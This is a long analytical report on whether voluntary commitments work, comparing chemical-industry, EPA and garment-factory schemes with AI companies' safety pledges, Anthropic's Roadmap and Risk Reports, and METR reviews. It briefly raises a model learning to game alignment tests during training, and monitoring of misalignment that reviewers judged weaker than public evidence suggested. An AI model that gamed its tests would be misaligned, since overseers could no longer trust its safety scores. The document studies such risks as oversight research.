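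Joining an environmental programme could make a company dirtier. King and Lenox suggest that the programme worked as a smokescreen, because outsiders find it harder to tell careful and careless companies apart when both belong to the same scheme. The careless ones then face less pressure. A shared AI safety pledge could have the same effect if nobody outside the companies can compare what they do.

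Responsible Care did better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and again corrected for which companies joined. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3 per cent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller reduction would have saved about $180 million a year.

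The same programme, which had no real penalties, seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution. This is probably because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. For an AI company, securing its model weights is more like preventing an explosion, and delaying a dangerous model is more like cutting pollution.

### What outside certification added

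The association began to require outside certification in 2005. According to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), accredited auditors visited each company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company had to renew its certificate every three years. The auditors checked that the company had a management system (procedures for setting goals and tracking progress), but they didn't require emissions below any particular level.

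The published version of the study, by Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to test whether certification made emissions at member plants fall faster after 2005, relative to emissions at other plants. It found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

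Both studies could still have missed a small benefit. Certification may also have had little left to add, because by 2002 the law covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988. But the results are a reason not to assume that every kind of outside inspection works. An auditor who checks only procedures can approve a plant whose pollution never falls, and the yearly outside check of Anthropic's policy has the same limit.

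The association modelled its certificate on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management systems. Any company can choose to have a plant certified under it. Like the association's certificate, ISO 14001 involves outside audits but doesn't require a particular level of emissions. The evidence for ISO 14001 is more encouraging. Vidovic and colleagues reviewed the research and singled out two studies as the most systematic, Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006). Both found that certified plants reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones. Russo (2009) found that emissions fell further the longer a plant had been certified, but King and colleagues (2005) found no link between certification and lower emissions.

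The two schemes' results may differ because of who got certified. Responsible Care required every member to get certified, whereas companies choose ISO 14001, and those that choose it may already be planning to improve. Potoski and Prakash tried to compare similar companies, so this may not explain their whole result. They concluded that outside audits could help companies keep their commitments even if the findings stay private.

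Inspection seems to work best when somebody can act on the findings. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another. Twice the institute passed its findings to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, credited it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. But nuclear power was an easier case, because there were fewer companies and regulation limited competition between them.

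### The 33/50 Program

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried a different kind of voluntary scheme, with a numerical target. In 1991 it began asking companies to help reduce national releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 per cent by 1992 and by 50 per cent by 1995, compared with 1988. Nearly 1,300 companies joined, only 13 per cent of those eligible, but they were responsible for more than 60 per cent of the releases.

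Companies could choose their own goals. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) notes that companies faced no penalty for refusing to join or for dropping out later. The agency mostly offered good publicity, including certificates. But the law already required companies to report their releases, so the public could see whether they were falling.

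The target appeared to succeed. According to the agency's final report, EPA (1999), releases fell from 1.496 billion pounds in 1988 to 748 million in 1994, reaching the 50 per cent goal a year early. By 1995 participants had cut their releases by 64 per cent, and other companies had cut theirs by 40 per cent. The agency could check the pledges of 779 companies, and 593 of them (76 per cent) had met their pledges.

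The orchestra problem applies here too. The 593 successful companies had together pledged to cut 316 million pounds from their 1988 level. By 1990, before the programme began, they had already cut 149 million, almost half of what they later pledged. They eventually cut 492 million pounds in total, which suggests that most of the pledges weren't very demanding.

The other 186 companies resemble the five firms that ignored the target in the example. They had pledged to cut their releases by 54 million pounds but cut only 14 million, all of it before the programme began. Between 1990 and 1995 their releases rose by about 1 per cent. This made little difference to the national total because the other participants cut far more than they had promised, but it would have mattered more to people living near the 186 companies' plants.

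### What caused the fall in toxic releases

The companies' overall progress also had causes other than the programme. According to a summary of *Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, companies that hadn't joined made 26 per cent of the reductions, and 40 per cent of the reductions came before the programme started. The United States was phasing out two of the 17 chemicals under an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, because they damage the ozone layer. Companies also expected tighter rules on some of the others under a 1990 air pollution law.

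None of this explains the whole fall in releases. Measured from 1990 instead of 1988, releases still fell by 55 per cent at participating companies and 36 per cent at the rest, according to the agency's figures. Releases of the 15 target chemicals that don't harm the ozone layer fell by half between 1988 and 1995. Releases of all 17 target chemicals fell by 47 per cent between 1990 and 1995, compared with only 25 per cent for other toxic chemicals.

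Economists who tried to isolate the programme's effect have reached different results. In *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, Khanna and Damon (1999) studied chemical firms, corrected for which of them joined, and found that participation led to a statistically significant fall in releases between 1991 and 1993. Vidovic and Khanna later studied 2,034 plants owned by 197 participating companies and found that plants that had individually signed up did no better than those that hadn't.

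*Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) found the opposite, that participating plants cut their releases significantly faster than other plants. An early version, *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (Bi and Khanna, 2008), estimated that participants' annual rate of reduction was 35 per cent higher.

The studies disagree partly because they compare different plants. Vidovic and Khanna compared only plants owned by companies that had joined, so they would miss the effect if a company's pledge led all its plants to pollute less. Bi and Khanna also included plants owned by companies that had stayed out. They point out that some earlier researchers counted every plant of a participating company as a participant. In Bi and Khanna's data, only 1,033 of the 5,832 plants owned by participating companies had signed up, so counting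 the rest as participants could make a real effect look smaller.

The programme therefore probably sped up reductions at some plants, but it caused much less than the whole 50 per cent fall. Even the favourable studies can't completely rule out that managers signed up because they were already planning to cut pollution.

The target also influenced how companies reduced their releases. The agency wanted them to avoid producing toxic waste and considered treating it afterwards the least desirable method, but it counted every pound equally towards the goal. *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, 2017) studied about 12,000 plants and found that participation made them between 9 and 35 per cent more likely to adopt various methods of reducing pollution, with the strongest effect on treatment. Soon after the programme ended, plants also used less prevention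 for the target chemicals, while the increase in after-the-fact methods, especially treatment, lasted longer.

An AI company with a numerical target could behave similarly. If it promises to halve the number of successful jailbreaks, for example, it may block the known ones individually without fixing the underlying weakness.

### Factory audits and the Rana Plaza collapse

Clothing brands face an additional difficulty because they make promises about factories that other companies own. Nike responded to criticism in the 1990s by inspecting its suppliers. Richard Locke, Fei Qin and Alberto Brause (2007) analysed its audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries between 1998 and 2005. Conditions at almost 80 per cent of the suppliers stayed the same or got worse.

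Conditions seemed to improve much more where Nike also helped factories schedule their work and raise quality, since poor planning is one cause of excessive overtime. The study shows that factories can be inspected often and still improve very little. It had no comparable group of unaudited factories, so it can't show how bad conditions would have been without the audits.

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had checked factories in the building against buyers' codes of conduct, but the audits, like Responsible Care's certificates, didn't cover what mattered most, which in this case was the building's structure.

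Two groups of brands then promised to make their Bangladeshi suppliers safer. More than 200 companies, many of them European, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with two global trade unions. The Accord was legally binding, and the unions could take a brand to arbitration if it broke its commitments. Walmart, Gap and other mainly North American companies instead formed their own Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which gave unions no such power.

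The unions took two brands to arbitration, and in 2018 one of the brands agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at its suppliers. A brand that neglected its promises to the Alliance faced no comparable claim from workers' representatives.

At the factories, though, both schemes reported that about nine tenths of the repairs their inspectors had called for were complete by the end of 2018. The Accord's tighter obligations applied to the brands, so the similar repair rates don't show that those obligations made no difference. Both schemes sent engineers to inspect the buildings, and a factory owner who refused to make repairs could lose important customers under either one. The brands and factories also differed between the two, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a binding contract. The arbitration cases suggest that this effect would be easiest to see when a brand wanted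 to stop paying attention.

### A randomised trial of enforcement

The economist Laura Boudreau dealt with the problem of who joins by assigning factories at random. Bangladeshi law requires larger factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many factories ignored the requirement or had committees that did little. In an experiment with 84 factories, the Alliance's brands began enforcing the law immediately at some and later at the others.

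Enforcement made the factories more likely to comply with the law and slightly improved measured safety. Boudreau found no sign that it made them less productive. Most of the improvement came from factories that were already better managed, which suggests that some of the others lacked the ability to comply.

The factories that went first were chosen at random, so the difference can't be due to more responsible owners volunteering. But the brands used inspections and commercial pressure together, so we can't tell from the trial how much either would have achieved alone. The trial is still the best evidence among these cases that enforcing a modest minimum can change what companies do, because both groups of factories were subject to the same law but only one had customers who insisted on it.

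The trial also shows that a voluntary organisation can make a rule more binding on others. The Alliance's members had avoided letting unions enforce the members' own promises, but they could still enforce Bangladeshi law on their suppliers by threatening to buy elsewhere. A government could similarly use procurement to hold AI developers to minimum requirements.

### H&M's living-wage pledge

The clothing company H&M set a much more ambitious goal in November 2013. It said that its most important suppliers should have pay structures to provide a fair living wage by 2018, which would cover about 850,000 workers. A living wage is enough to support a worker's family, and is often far above the legal minimum in countries that make clothes.

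In 2018 the Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour groups, interviewed workers at H&M suppliers in several countries and reported that none of them earned a living wage. The campaign chose only a small number of factories, so its interviews couldn't establish what every supplier paid. H&M replied that it had exceeded its goals, citing the number of factories that had adopted better systems for setting wages or had elected worker representatives.

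The two sides disagreed partly about what H&M had promised. Most readers in 2013 would have expected workers to be earning a living wage five years later, but the wording also allowed H&M to count pay systems that might eventually lead to one. The new systems may have been worthwhile, and H&M might not have introduced them without the pledge, but a company can introduce a pay system without anyone's wages reaching the promised level.

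H&M could have published the wage it was aiming for in each country, along with what its suppliers actually paid. The goal would have been just as ambitious and still carried no penalty, but workers could have checked those figures against their payslips.

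## Compliance with AI safety commitments

AI companies have been making safety commitments to governments since 2023, and outsiders have tried to check whether the companies kept them. The evidence comes mostly from documents the companies chose to publish, and it is more limited than the evidence on American chemical plants, which had to report their emissions by law.

### The White House commitments

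In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

- have insiders and outsiders try to break their models
- share information about risks with governments and with each other
- protect unreleased model weights
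- encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- report publicly on what their models can and can't do
- research the risks of AI to society
- use AI to help solve society's greatest challenges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the text of the commitments. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question described. Two researchers scored every answer separately, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

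The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13 per cent.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. The researchers looked for cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on staff access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two points out of three, and eleven companies got none. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores. If Amazon and Google, the other two companies, got one point each, the total is 8 out of 48, or 17 per cent.

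A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company protected its weights, so the company may still have protected them. Companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. Some of the eleven companies also do little model development, so they have few weights to protect. Still, each of the three security measures was disclosed by at least one company, so the others could probably have said more.

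Other scores were too generous. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92 per cent, but many companies got full marks because they don't make sound or image models. Among the eight that do, the average was 84 per cent. Every company got a point for reporting its models' capabilities, which it would want to do anyway to attract customers.

The commitments were also narrower in scope than the scoring. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model released by then. The September version covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its leading model at the end of 2024, so some low scores may not reflect broken promises.

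A journalist at *MIT Technology Review* had tried a different method in 2024, asking the first seven companies what they had done. Six replied. Wang and colleagues report that the replies gave good evidence of work on testing and watermarking, but less on sharing information and reporting. The two methods produced broadly similar results, although both depend on what companies were willing to say.

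### The Seoul commitments

Companies made more specific promises at a summit in Seoul the following year. The British government published the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 21 May. By METR's count, sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later.

According to the law firm Freshfields, the main promises were that each company would publish a safety framework with thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and release the details before a summit in France in early 2025. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds.

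The promise to publish a framework is easy to check. According to METR, 12 of the 20 companies had published one by December 2025, ten months after the French summit. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six had published nothing that METR counted: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

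The deadline seems to have led several companies to write frameworks they might otherwise have put off, even though there was no formal penalty for missing it. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced more than half of the existing frameworks in 2025, and some appeared in the week of the summit.

The safety frameworks themselves were often weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 54 per cent, so most companies could have done much better by using practices already in other companies' frameworks.

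Some frameworks also have escape clauses. The Seoul text had none, and critics asked whether a framework that includes them fulfilled the commitment. A company that publishes such a framework has kept its promise to publish one but weakened its promise not to deploy a model that is too dangerous.

The promise not to deploy is the most important of the three and the hardest to check. A company breaks it by releasing a model whose risk, as measured by tests the company usually runs itself, is above a threshold the company defined. Stelling and colleagues found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them.

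### A 2026 assessment of nine developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest recent comparison. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded them. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Anthropic came first with 2.66, on a scale where an A is 4 and a C is 2. OpenAI got 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

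These grades measure the quality of a company's safety practices, not whether it keeps its promises. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, still had no published framework two years after promising one in Seoul. Alibaba and DeepSeek had none either, but they never signed the Seoul commitments. The institute gave all three almost the same advice about publishing a framework, yet a compliance rate for those commitments would include only Z.ai's failure.

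The index also gives reasons to doubt that developers will keep their promise not to deploy dangerous models. Four leading developers had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Thresholds also need someone with the authority to act when a model crosses them, but OpenAI's leaders could override its internal safety advisers, and it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release that executives wanted.

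The experts' grades are partly subjective, and the institute doesn't publish each expert's scores. The index is more useful for finding facts that others can check, such as whether a framework exists, than for judging small differences between companies.

### Anthropic's Roadmap, February to October 2026

Anthropic's Roadmap is better evidence about ambitious targets, because the company archives the old wording of its goals and logs changes. The table covers every goal listed in the Roadmap up to 19 October 2026. The three goals still open from the original Roadmap aren't in the archive, but the log has no later date for them, so they appear to date from February.

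| Goal | Set | First target date | Outcome by 19 October | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one to three experimental security projects | 19 February | 1 April | Anthropic had chosen two by 2 April | None |
| Write a report on data retention | 19 February | 1 April | Finished 29 March, with no new goal set | None |
| Publish ambitious policy proposals | 19 February | 1 July | Anthropic counted this as complete on 8 July | None |
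| Check that training and models follow Claude's constitution | 19 February | 1 October | Retired 19 October, partly unfinished | 10 July: new rule for when to update the public text |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outsiders | 19 February | 1 January 2027 | Finished 6 October | None |
| Plan a highly secure research environment | 2 April | 15 May | "Broadly achieved" by 30 September | 5 May: target moved to 30 September |
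| Build a prototype that traces outputs to model weights | 2 April | 30 September | Finished by 30 September | Renamed, with a broader choice of methods |
| Make many security improvements | February | 1 July 2027 | Open | 19 October: two areas added |
| Automate investigations of attacks | February | 1 January 2027 | Open | None |
| Monitor all critical AI development | February | 1 January 2027 | Open | None |
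| Propose a policy on embedded evaluators | 19 October | 15 December 2026 | Open | None |
| Propose a policy on the pace of AI, or explain why not | 19 October | 15 January 2027 | Open | None |

By its own account, Anthropic completed six of the seven goals that were no longer open, or 86 per cent. If only goals completed by their original dates count, the rate is between 43 and 71 per cent. Anthropic clearly met three on time: the data-retention report, the jailbreak goal and the prototype. It may also have chosen its security projects and finished its policy proposals on time, since it announced these one day and one week after their respective target dates. It missed the original date for the secure environment and never finished the alignment goal.

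The jailbreak goal is the clearest success. Anthropic built an automated system and tested it on eight questions from its bug bounty programme, against three generations of its classifiers. The system beat the best attempt by an outsider in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the outsiders had weeks or months. Anthropic had been moderately confident of meeting the goal, and it finished almost three months early.

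The February goal covered only chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic ran the comparison on its biological classifiers. The goal required the internal findings to be "more substantial in aggregate" than the outsiders' findings, but it didn't specify the comparison Anthropic eventually used. Beating bounty hunters also doesn't show that the system can find everything a government's experts could.

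The work on a secure environment went less smoothly. Anthropic gave itself until 15 May to list the necessary components and estimate the costs and timelines. Ten days before the deadline, it moved the date to 30 September so that the people involved could work on more immediate security improvements. It ended up building trial environments, which went beyond the original plan, but did little of the planned work on physical security.

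The data-retention report was much easier. Anthropic finished it three days early and had six weeks to set a new goal or announce that it wouldn't. It chose not to set one because it thought its internal processes would keep the work going, and it announced that decision. This met its commitment in full, but the public no longer had a date by which to expect better practices.

The alignment goal concerned Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic kept the document public and reported on how well its models followed it. But it tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended, and it stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data because the checks had found nothing that existing reviews missed. This could mean the existing reviews were good or the new checks weren't sensitive enough. Planting known problems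 in the data would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

In February, Anthropic was highly confident about most of the alignment assessment but only moderately confident about the parts that used interpretability (studying a model's internal workings). It made interpretability an important part of its assessments but fell short on the testing it had been more confident about. This is a reason to record its forecasts and check them, though one example can't show that they are bad.

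### Whether Anthropic lowered its goals

Anthropic says it will try not to make its goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. None of the changes clearly breaks that promise, partly because a violation would be hard to identify. When Anthropic postponed the secure environment, it said it had found a better use for its staff. A company with too few engineers for two projects could give the same explanation, and only insiders could tell whether it would have met the original deadline.

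Anthropic's handling of the alignment goal is more troubling. It gave a reason for stopping the routine data checks, but not for doing less testing than planned. It retired the goal 18 days after the target date. That left Anthropic with no dated alignment goal, only a plan to publish the current constitution within 90 days of using a model trained on it. In effect, Anthropic had replaced an ambitious target with a modest minimum it was already meeting.

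Other changes made the commitments more demanding. In October Anthropic added the physical security of its data centres and the security of its computing platforms to its largest security goal, which isn't due until July 2027. If it meets the expanded goal on time, that will be good evidence that a company can raise its own targets without a regulator.

### A duty to publish a Risk Report

Anthropic's easiest firm duty to check is publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. It published one in February and another on 14 August. It also publicly raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from very low to low, an unwelcome change described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

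Anthropic disclosed a more serious problem in the same report. The classifiers against biological weapons that it introduced in May 2025 did not run on its contractors' chats for the next eleven months. Anthropic's policy allows exemptions for trusted users, so this wasn't necessarily a breach. Even so, 133 million chats lacked a basic safeguard, and outsiders learned of it because Anthropic had promised to report on its risks.

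For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's evidence in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

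Anthropic kept its promise to publish a report but did not produce adequate evidence about the risk. This matters more as its models improve, because limited capability will no longer be a reason to think the risk is low. Anthropic could publish every report on time and still not notice that the risk had become high.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, because the reviewers had started before Anthropic gave a METR team broader access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing from the company.

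Outside criticism can also improve a report. In May, a review by METR (2026) found the February report's argument about automated research inadequate. METR then wrote an updated review that took account of planned changes, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. A duty to publish lets reviewers criticise a report, but Anthropic's policy doesn't require the company to satisfy them.

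### Vague and exact commitments

Vague promises are hard to score fairly. Two researchers in Wang and colleagues' study initially agreed on 76 per cent of the answers when scoring the White House commitments. But about half the answers were yes, so two people guessing at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The researchers blamed much of their disagreement on the wording.

The assessors tended to give companies the benefit of the doubt. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The commitment didn't say how much protection was enough. A company can therefore score well on a vague promise by doing something useful, even if that doesn't solve the problem.

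Anyone can see that six companies had published no framework after the Seoul summit, or that Anthropic moved a deadline from May to September. But Anthropic also promised to test its alignment arguments "thoroughly", and readers depend on the company to tell them if it did less than it intended.

Comparing compliance rates for vague and exact promises is risky because companies may break vague promises just as often as exact ones without anyone noticing. Companies may also make exact promises only when they expect to keep them, as Anthropic did with its data-retention report.

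A precisely worded commitment also needs consequences for failing to meet it. xAI set an exact limit on how often a model may lie, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment, and called the company's thresholds effectively non-binding.

Some safety promises are also hard to make precise with current methods. The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can clearly verify or disprove. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that a model may do well on an alignment test because it learned to game the test during training. An exact score would then give a false impression of safety. For now, companies can more easily be precise about what they will do, such as running a particular test, than about how safe the result will be.

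Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state its goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. They suggest that companies publish a report six months later on what they did. Anthropic and other companies have since signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Evaluators could check measures that are too sensitive to publish, such as the details of weight security. Wang and colleagues had no way to check these.

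### Why the record can't settle what works

The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent on the White House commitments, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. The forum publishes advice on meeting safety commitments, so it may have helped. But its members include some of the richest and most closely watched AI companies, which could have done well without it.

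The companies that signed first also scored higher, averaging 69 per cent against 45 per cent for those that signed in September 2023. This largely reflects the same difference between forum members and other companies, because six of the first seven were members. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37 per cent, but Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024, so its score is weak evidence that early signing made little difference. With so few companies, one unusual case can change the result.

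Suppose a researcher follows four companies with minimum requirements and four with ambitious targets, and four of the eight end up with good safeguards. Even if the type of commitment made no difference, there would be about a 49 per cent chance that at least three of those four companies had the same type, because 34 of the 70 ways to choose four companies from eight put three or more in one group.

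The real comparison is even harder because AI companies, like the chemical companies, choose their own commitments. Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of this problem, but other conditions also change over time. Between February and October 2026, Anthropic worked under a new policy, but its models also became more capable, new state laws applied and public concern about AI grew. Any of these changes could have affected how hard it worked on its Roadmap.

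Rost is similarly cautious about the voluntary commitments, and couldn't tell whether their weak design or the technology itself caused their problems.

A government could learn more by introducing the same requirement at different companies at different times, in a random order, as Boudreau did with factories in Bangladesh. There are too few frontier developers for this method alone to detect a small effect. But embedded evaluators could also count how often a promised safeguard failed to run, as happened with Anthropic's classifiers on its contractors' chats. Researchers would then have many more data points than the yearly grades of a handful of companies.

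## Whether costly thresholds distort the judgement that they have been crossed

A company can keep an if-then commitment for years by concluding, after each test, that its new model hasn't crossed the threshold. If crossing it would force the company to stop work, the people who run the tests will feel pressure to conclude that the model hasn't. A strict rule could therefore make a company's measurements less trustworthy.

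Karnofsky felt this pressure under Anthropic's old policy, to conclude that models hadn't crossed the higher thresholds and that the safeguards for those thresholds were on schedule. He doesn't think it led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. But he had worked on the old policy, which gave him a reason to defend those decisions, and he wanted to replace it, which gave him a reason to stress the pressure.

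The cost of declaring that a threshold has been crossed can affect when even an honest company does so. Suppose a company would lose 10 by missing a real crossing, and can avoid the loss by declaring it. If declaring costs 1, because it only requires extra tests, the company should declare as soon as it sees more than a 10 per cent chance that the model has crossed. If declaring requires a halt that costs 8, the company should wait until the chance is above 80 per cent. Two honest companies with the same data could therefore declare a crossing many months apart if one faces extra tests and the other a halt.

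The evidence can stay ambiguous for months. Anthropic activated its third-level protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after a well-funded randomised trial. Anthropic accepted the protections on weak evidence, and although they took a lot of work, they let it keep releasing models. It never declared that a model had crossed a threshold that would have stopped releases, though perhaps no model had.

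### Blue-sky days in China

Air pollution offers a better test, because cities report thousands of readings on both sides of a fixed limit. Chinese cities used to measure and report their own air quality. A day counted as a "blue-sky day" if the city's pollution index was 100 or lower. The number of these days affected how the government evaluated local officials, so a reading of 101 instead of 100 could hurt them.

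In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2014) looked for signs of false reporting in pollution data from 2001 to 2010. Weather and traffic change pollution gradually, so a city should have about as many days just above the limit as just below it. About half the cities had a suspicious break at the limit in their figures for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across). The suspicious reports tended to come on days when false figures would have been hardest to notice.

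Some cities might have closed factories for a day when they were near the limit, which would also produce fewer readings just above it. Ghanem and Zhang therefore called their evidence suggestive. Stronger evidence came when China installed automatic monitors. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* that reported PM10 rose by 35 per cent as soon as a city's monitoring became automatic. Actual pollution is very unlikely to have risen that much at the same moment.

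A Chinese city that crossed the limit faced consequences much smaller than having to shut down its economy, such as a worse evaluation, but these were apparently enough to distort the numbers. A company that replaces a mandatory halt with a milder penalty may therefore reduce the pressure on its evaluators without removing it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A trial in India kept the penalties but changed who measured emissions. The state of Gujarat required its most polluting plants to have private auditors measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could lose a client.

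*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate work.

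The remaining plants kept the old system. Their auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as in China. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution levels follow a bell curve, a plant in the middle of the range would become cleaner than about 58 per cent of plants were under the old system. The limits and the legal penalties hadn't changed, so accurate measurement made the existing rules more effective.

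The old system already used outside auditors, which suggests that an evaluator's independence depends on more than working for a different organisation. The trial introduced several changes together, so its results don't show which mattered most. In the trial, a second engineer could also return to the same chimney and measure it again, an advantage that AI evaluators lack.

### Anthropic's automated research threshold

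In 2026 Anthropic removed the halt from its policy and later declared that it had met the policy's threshold for automated research. The table shows what Anthropic's policy or the law required at each step.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Required or voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its promise to halt | Voluntary |
| 8 July | A new definition of the threshold takes effect | Voluntary |
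| 14 August | Anthropic reports that AI has not yet doubled its rate of progress | Its policy requires regular Risk Reports |
| 2 November | It tells investors that it may soon meet the threshold | Securities law requires companies selling shares to disclose major risks |
| 5 November | METR publishes two reports on Anthropic's progress | Voluntary, because Anthropic had not declared any model past the threshold |
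| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold | The disclosure rules still applied, but its policy did not require a halt |
| 30 November | It announces a delay in training and a pause in releasing new advanced models | Voluntary |

The July definition uses a demanding baseline. Version 2.2 of the policy compared progress with the average from early 2018 to early 2024, which Anthropic put at roughly 35-fold a year. At that rate, two years of progress in one would be about a thousandfold gain (35 × 35 = 1,225). As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the new version sets the threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to the research.

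All else equal, using the fastest earlier rate as the baseline instead of an average makes the threshold harder to meet. A company that wanted to delay a finding that the threshold had been crossed might choose that baseline. But it is also a sensible way to avoid crediting AI with progress that humans had already achieved without it.

Anthropic's August Risk Report put AI's acceleration of research very close to the threshold. The public version said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

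METR calculated from one of the private report's indicators that the factor was 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A figure just under the limit of 2 resembles the Chinese readings, but a single figure can't show a pattern. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not yet been crossed.

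Anthropic had dropped the mandatory halt six months before the August wording, so fear of a halt can't explain it. The company might still have wanted to avoid bad publicity or the extra outside review that the policy requires for models past the threshold. Or its staff may have believed that the factor was below 2. Either way, removing the halt wasn't enough to make the public account as frank as the private one.

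### METR's estimates

METR approached the question differently in its two reports of 5 November. In one, it reviewed the August Risk Report and found that the July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. In the other, it studied more broadly how fast Anthropic was progressing by October.

For the broader study, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and that the team held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

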